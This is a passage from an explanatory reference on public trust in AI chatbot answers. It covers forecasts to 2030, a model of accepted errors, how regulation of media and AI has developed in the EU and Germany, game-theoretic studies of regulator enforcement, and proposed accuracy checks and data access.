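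Other forecasts are harder to check. *What Will 2026 Mean for Journalism?* includes a prediction headlined *The newsroom's AI has an agenda*. The Convovo study supports the idea that some models lean towards a party, but it did not examine newsrooms. AI News Dashboard reported that news executives surveyed by the Reuters Institute expected traffic from search engines to fall by another 43% within three years, after it fell by a third in 2025. That forecast can be checked around 2029. If the executives are right, publishers will have less money for the reporting that AI answers draw on, and the answers could become less accurate.

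These forecasts cover use, content and traffic, not how much people will trust the answers. The record gives little reason to assume that trust will rise and fall with use.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Four cases are too few to calculate odds from, and they are not independent. Search engines list newspaper articles, social media carry television clips, and competition from websites probably helped lower trust in the older press. AI answers draw on all of them. Most of the evidence is American. Pollsters have also changed their questions, or asked the same ones after the public had come to understand them differently.

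The polls also began at different stages in each medium's history. Gallup began asking about the mass media in 1972, long after newspapers and television had reached nearly everyone. Pew asked about the fairness of search engines when more than half of Americans already used them, and the Wikipedia figure dates from the site's fourteenth year. Polls on AI answers began within two years of ChatGPT's release. No older medium has a comparable record of its early years, so nobody knows whether the flat trust in AI answers in 2025–26 is typical of a young medium.

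### Forecasts to 2030

The probabilities below are this reference's own judgement. Each forecast lapses if the pollster stops asking the question or changes it substantially.

| Forecast for 2030 | Starting point | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25% of people across the Digital News Report's markets use chatbots for news weekly | 10% in 2026 | 60% |
| At least 25% of people in those markets trust news from chatbots | 20% in 2026 | 40% |
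| Trust among people who use chatbots for news is below its 2026 level | 44% in 2026 | 55% |
| More than 30% of Americans trust AI information most or almost all of the time | 21% in March 2026 | 35% |
| Between 12% and 30% do | As above | 55% |
| Fewer than 12% do | As above | 10% |
| By then, a national poll has found a gap of 20 points or more between the parties in trust in Grok | No repeated measure | 75% |
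| By then, a national poll has found such a gap for ChatGPT | No repeated measure | 20% |
| By then, OpenAI has dropped its promise that ads do not influence answers | Promise in force | 20% |

Use of chatbots for news would pass 25% if growth fell somewhere between the steady and the proportional paths. Even if every new user became as trusting as present users, 25% use would raise trust in chatbot news to only about 24%. For trust to reach 25% or more, use would have to grow very fast or opinion would have to change, which better accuracy might bring about. The main reason to expect lower trust among users is that late adopters may be less trusting than present users.

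The three forecasts are that Americans' trust in AI answers will climb, plateau or fall. A plateau is most likely, at 55%, because trust in search and in social media changed little over about a decade. The probability is not higher because American poll results sometimes change quickly, as they did for trust in the mass media in 2004 and after 2016. A climb is more likely than a fall because trust has more room to rise from 21% than to fall, and because the answers are improving.

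A poll would probably find a partisan split in trust in Grok, since its owner and its answers to forced-choice political questions already have partisan associations. ChatGPT has a much broader public, and tailoring its answers to users may keep supporters of both parties content, but a prominent politician's campaign against OpenAI could change that quickly. OpenAI will probably keep its promise about ads, because breaking it openly would hurt the company more than finding new kinds of advertising that technically respect it, such as sponsored agents.

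## What misplaced trust means for oversight

If trust in AI answers stays level while use keeps growing, polls will give little warning of harm. Regulators, courts, professional bodies, researchers and users can oversee an information intermediary only if somebody notices its errors, and people who trust a source too much notice few of its errors. Those who trust it too little may reject its accurate answers along with its mistakes, which is why O'Neill argued for well-placed trust instead of simply more trust.

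### Accepted errors

Since the harm depends on how many wrong answers people act on, the figure to watch is the number they accept without checking:

*accepted errors = answers × error rate × share accepted unchecked*

Suppose a new chatbot gives 100 answers and gets 20% of them wrong. Its users are wary and accept only 30% of answers without checking, so they accept six wrong answers. A few years later it gives 1,000 answers and gets only 5% wrong, but its users have grown used to it and accept 90% without checking. They now accept 45 wrong answers. The error rate has fallen by three-quarters, but the chatbot gives ten times as many answers and users accept three times the share. To keep the number of accepted errors at six, the error rate would have had to fall to about 0.7%.

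Better accuracy can therefore come with more total harm. It also comes with more benefit, since the number of correct answers that people accept rises from 24 to 855. Users are probably better off overall, but the people who act on the 45 errors may not be the ones who gain from the 855 correct answers. The errors can also matter more, since one wrong drug dose can do more harm than many correct answers about opening hours do good.

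The calculation assumes that people accept right and wrong answers equally often. This is roughly true for hard questions, where participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues could barely tell the two apart. People probably catch more mistakes on familiar subjects.

A company knows how many answers its chatbot gives, and outside checkers can estimate the error rate, but hardly anyone measures how often people accept those answers without checking them.

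### Early use, mass adoption and decline

When few people use a medium, trusting it too much does little harm overall and creates little demand for rules, because early enthusiasts seldom complain. Trusting it too little creates more demand, but often for the wrong rules, because people who hardly know the medium ask for protection from what they imagine it does. In 1938, American radio networks agreed to stop broadcasting fictional news flashes after newspapers reported a national panic that hardly happened.

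Over-trust does the most damage after mass adoption, when people accept the most errors. Satisfied users do not complain, so politicians hear little about these errors. Advertising in search results followed this pattern. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2002), replying to a campaign group's complaint, cited a survey in which 60% of internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently, so they could not have complained about the practice. FTC staff found that 11 of the 12 search sites they examined did separate paid results from the rest, but some used headings as vague as "Spotlight" or "Products and Services".

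The FTC first asked search engines to label paid results more clearly, and took no formal action. In 2013 it wrote again, to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones, because paid results had become harder to recognise. The Next Web's *FTC tells search engines to better distinguish between search results and advertisements* (2013) quoted the agency as having "observed a decline in compliance" since the first letter. Yet in Pew's polls searchers were almost as likely to call search engines fair in 2012 as in 2004, so anyone relying on those polls would have missed the decline in labelling.

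A few sceptics made the complaints that satisfied users did not. The campaign group Commercial Alert filed the 2001 complaint, and Search Engine Land's *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance*, by a journalist who had covered search since 1996, accused the FTC of failing to enforce its own guidance. A small, well-informed minority that trusts a popular source too little can therefore be useful to everyone else.

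When trust in a medium declines, demand for oversight grows, but people may distrust the overseers too. Supporters of each party suspect that the other party will use new rules against them, and those who still trust their own side's outlets treat scrutiny of those outlets as an attack. Americans already have less confidence in the government to regulate AI than in companies to develop it responsibly.

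### How long rules took to follow

| Starting point | Response | Time taken | Power over those it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First regular American broadcasts, November 1920 | Radio Act, February 1927 | About 6 years | Licences |
| Van Doren's quiz-show confession, November 1959 | Law against rigged contests, September 1960 | 10 months | Criminal penalties |
| Complaint about paid search results, July 2001 | FTC letters, June 2002 | 11 months | Advice, with possible action under general law |
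| Phone-hacking revelations, July 2011 | Newspapers' own regulator, September 2014 | About 3 years | Contracts with willing members |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | EU duty to disclose AI, August 2026 | 3 years 8 months | Fines |

The law on quiz shows came fastest, after a single obvious wrong that nobody would defend. It banned the rigging of broadcast contests but did not cover news. Congress passed the Radio Act because stations were drowning out one another's signals, not because of distrust. The act created a commission to allocate frequencies and required licence holders to serve the public interest.

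Rules for the press came more slowly and were weaker. During the Second World War, Time Inc. paid for a commission of mostly academics, led by Robert Hutchins of the University of Chicago. In 1947 the Hutchins Commission urged newspapers to give a truthful and comprehensive account of the day's events, and proposed an independent agency to report on their performance every year. Many newspapers resented the advice. The National News Council, a body of roughly this kind, did not open until 1973. It closed in 1984, after the New York Times and others had refused to cooperate.

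Lord Justice Leveson proposed a stronger version for Britain in November 2012, with an independent press regulator and an outside body to certify it. Most national newspapers instead joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which never applied for certification. Impress, the regulator that did apply, has mainly small publishers as members. Parliament had passed a provision that could have made publishers outside a certified regulator pay their opponents' legal costs, but no government brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. Hardly any Britons trusted tabloid journalists by then, but their distrust gave them no means of making newspapers join a certified regulator.

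### Rules for AI answers in late 2026

Neither of the two EU laws that bear on AI answers sets a standard of accuracy for them. The Digital Services Act of 2022 puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health, and pay for independent audits. Lawyers disagreed over whether a service that composes answers counted as a search engine. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. In February 2026, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* argued that the European Commission should treat such a service as a search engine.

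The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026. By then ChatGPT had a reported 159 million monthly users, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect supervision over the coming months to settle many of the open questions. The user threshold for designation spares small companies the strictest duties, but it also means that those duties apply only after mass adoption.

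The AI Act's transparency duties, under Article 50, took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. Publishers of AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a law firm's account of the Commission's guidance, explains that calling a chatbot an "assistant" or burying the notice in the terms and conditions is not enough. The European Union gave older systems until 2 December to mark their output, and that date has passed. Companies that fail to comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

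The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* present these duties as a way to help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". That is a better aim than raising trust, but the duties do little to achieve it. A label shows readers where a text came from, but not how often such texts are wrong. In Li and Aral's experiment, an AI label barely lowered trust. If people already know they are reading an AI summary, as most probably do, a notice gives them no new reason to check it.

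In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that had wrongly linked Munich publishers to scams. Search engines had lighter duties because the internet would be unusable without them. According to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the court did not extend this protection to the summaries, because ordinary links already make the web navigable and the summaries contained claims that were not in any of the cited pages. The court also rejected the argument that users should verify the answers.

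Google is appealing the ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*) and still maintains that "people can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, 2026, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI overviews are Google's own words*). People can verify the answers, but participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment mostly did not. The ruling covers false statements about identifiable people and firms, who have a reason to sue. Nobody has the same reason to sue over a wrong date or a muddled account of a tax law.

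### The case for acting early, and the Fairness Doctrine as a test

The accepted-errors calculation suggests that complaints may be rarest when errors do the most harm, which is one reason to act before trust is high. Another is that change becomes harder with time. ChatGPT's many advertisers, for instance, now have an interest in how the product works, and the British press shows how well an established industry can resist change. The philosopher David Collingridge wrote in 1980 that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but hard to change by the time the harm is clear.

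Collingridge's point also counts against early rules, because legislators may regulate the wrong thing. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the delay only postponed the Act's excessive demands.

Critics of early rules also argue that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than new rivals, so rules may protect whoever is already ahead. They add that rules about information may give governments control over speech. The Fairness Doctrine is a good test of both objections. In 1949 the Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and to air opposing views on them. This was an early rule for television, which few American households had then. The Supreme Court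 upheld it in 1969, reasoning that frequencies were scarce, and the commission abandoned it in 1987.

The critics were largely right about government control. The broadcaster Fred Friendly later documented how Democrats in the 1960s organised monitoring of right-wing radio programmes and demanded free time to reply, hoping stations would find the programmes too costly to carry. The commission rejected most complaints, but small stations could not count on that and had to pay for a lawyer either way. In 1985 the commission itself concluded that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial issues.

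The evidence that the fairness doctrine protected incumbents is weaker. It did burden small stations more than the networks. Political talk radio also grew quickly after the doctrine ended in 1987, as one would expect if the doctrine had kept it off the air, but AM stations had lost their music listeners to FM and needed something else to broadcast.

There is also no good evidence that the doctrine preserved trust. Strong confidence in the press fell around 1980, while the doctrine was in force. Confidence in newspapers fell too, although the doctrine never applied to them.

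These objections are strongest against rules that ask an official to judge whether coverage is balanced. A law requiring politically neutral chatbots would give every new government a way to pressure the companies that make them. The objections are weaker against a duty to label advertisements or to let outsiders count errors, though even an error count could become political if officials chose the questions. Measurement is also the one step that makes little sense to postpone, because pollsters and researchers have no readings from before most past scandals and failures, and nobody can collect them now. It is probably best to require measurement early and delay rules about content until the measurements show a need for them.

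### What happens if users trust regulators blindly

Even a well-designed rule needs somebody to enforce it. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, studied enforcement with evolutionary game theory, which models how behaviour spreads when people copy others who are doing better. In their model, users either adopt an AI system or stay away, developers either build it safely at extra cost or cut corners, and regulators either pay to enforce the rules or save the money. The model measures trust by adoption, so trust here is closer to reliance than to an opinion in a survey.

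Regulators in the model receive funding whenever users adopt AI. In the researchers' main example the funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 0.5. Suppose developers are already building safely. If users adopt AI whatever the regulator does, enforcing changes the regulator's payoff by:

*(4 − 0.5) − 4 = −0.5*

The regulator does better by doing nothing, so developers have no penalty to fear and cut corners as well. Users keep adopting unsafe AI if it still benefits them, and abandon it if it does them net harm. Raising the penalty for developers does not help, because no regulator imposes it.

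Now suppose users adopt AI only when the regulator has a good record. A regulator that stops enforcing loses its funding, so the gain from enforcing is:

*(4 − 0.5) − 0 = 3.5*

In simulations with these values, regulators enforced the rules, developers complied and users adopted the technology. When enforcement cost 5 instead of 0.5, the gain became −1 and the arrangement failed. Users who insisted on good regulation could then be worse off, because they also gave up imperfect AI that would have helped them.

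Alalawi and colleagues also tried rewarding regulators for each unsafe developer they caught. This could produce a cycle in which enforcement made developers behave, regulators relaxed because they had nobody left to catch, and unsafe development returned.

Many of the same researchers later built a second model, in which trust means checking less often. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) included users who check every time and users who, after three good experiences, check only a quarter of the time. In one set of simulations, the penalty for unsafe AI was a fifth of what safety cost developers. Developers still became safe when checking cost little, but they swung between safe and unsafe behaviour when each check cost an eighth of the benefit of a safe system. At a quarter of the benefit, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and the users left. When simulated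 users learned by trial and error, this collapse happened only when a check cost half the benefit.

Blind trust is dangerous in the first model, where a regulator has to choose to impose the penalty. In the second model the penalty is automatic, so blind trust is harmless if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

Neither model uses data about real regulators, and the result on blind trust depends heavily on how regulators are funded. A private audit firm that lives on fees from a growing market resembles the regulator in the model. The FTC resembles it much less because its budget comes from Congress, though Congress may also lose interest in an agency that nobody complains about. The model also assumes that everyone can see each regulator's record. Users who cannot tell whether a chatbot is right will find it even harder to judge whether an auditor is thorough. Alalawi and colleagues suggest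 that academics and commentators could tell users how thorough auditors are, and that governments could require auditors to register their planned tests in advance.

### Why general distrust is no safeguard

Replacing blind trust with general distrust would reduce the number of errors users accept, but they would also accept far fewer correct answers. In the accepted-errors example, the later chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong. If its users became suspicious and halved the share of answers they accepted unchecked, from 90% to 45%, accepted errors would fall from 45 to about 22 and accepted correct answers from 855 to about 428. For every error they avoided, users would have to check or do without 19 correct answers. This is because general distrust applies equally to all answers, and suspicion helps only if users direct it mostly at the wrong ones.

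General distrust also makes people doubt warnings. Someone who believes that all media lie has no reason to believe a newspaper's report that a chatbot is inventing court cases, or a fact-checker's correction. Such people still act on information, but they often choose sources that suit them, as partisans do with news outlets, and so lose the help of those best placed to correct them.

Overseers suffer in the same way. In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, users who always refuse AI, whatever regulators do, give them no more reason to enforce than users who always accept it. Good enforcement takes resources, and neither group rewards it. A public that assumes every regulator is corrupt or captured has a similar effect, because an agency gains nothing from being better than its reputation.

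### Practical measures

Regular, published accuracy checks would be the best way to show whether trust in AI answers is well placed. The broadcasters' study and NewsGuard's tests are a start, but they do not form a regular series. A useful series would put new questions to the same products every month, cover everyday subjects as well as well-known falsehoods, and publish results by topic, since a chatbot can be excellent on sport and poor on tax. AI companies should not choose the questions or grade the answers. Public funding would avoid that conflict but raise suspicion that the government had picked the questions, so an independent body would have to run the checks. Few users would read the results, but journalists, schools and companies that build on the models would, which may be enough to put pressure on developers.

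Error reporting by users is cheaper, but people report answers they can see are absurd, such as the advice to put glue on pizza, and miss the plausible ones. It works better when the answers are about the users themselves, because they know the facts. Charnley sent newspaper stories to the people in them for the same reason. The Munich publishers spotted the false claims about themselves at once, but they had to go to court. A quick way to get corrections would help others like them. AI companies could also tell the particular users who received a wrong answer that it was wrong, which newspapers could never do. Newspapers seldom corrected the errors that Maier followed up, so there is little reason to expect companies to do this voluntarily.

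Showing only links to sources may make over-trust worse, since even bad references can raise trust. It helps more to show the supporting passage next to each claim, because relevant passages sped up checking in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. This reduces the effort of checking, which the results of Bashir and colleagues depend on. A passage can still mislead if the system leaves out the sentence that contradicts it, so outside checkers would have to test the passages too.

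We can learn how many wrong answers people accept only if outside researchers get access to chatbot companies' data. Browsing records like those of Shi and colleagues do not include what users asked. The Digital Services Act allows approved researchers to request data from the largest services, which will include ChatGPT, to study systemic risks. They would need samples of questions and answers, and records of what users did next. Conversations with chatbots contain medical worries and family quarrels, so researchers would have to work with anonymised records or inside the company's own systems. Recruiting volunteers who agree to share their chats avoids this privacy problem, but the Princeton study of election answers recruited only 160, and people willing to be watched may check their answers more carefully than others do.
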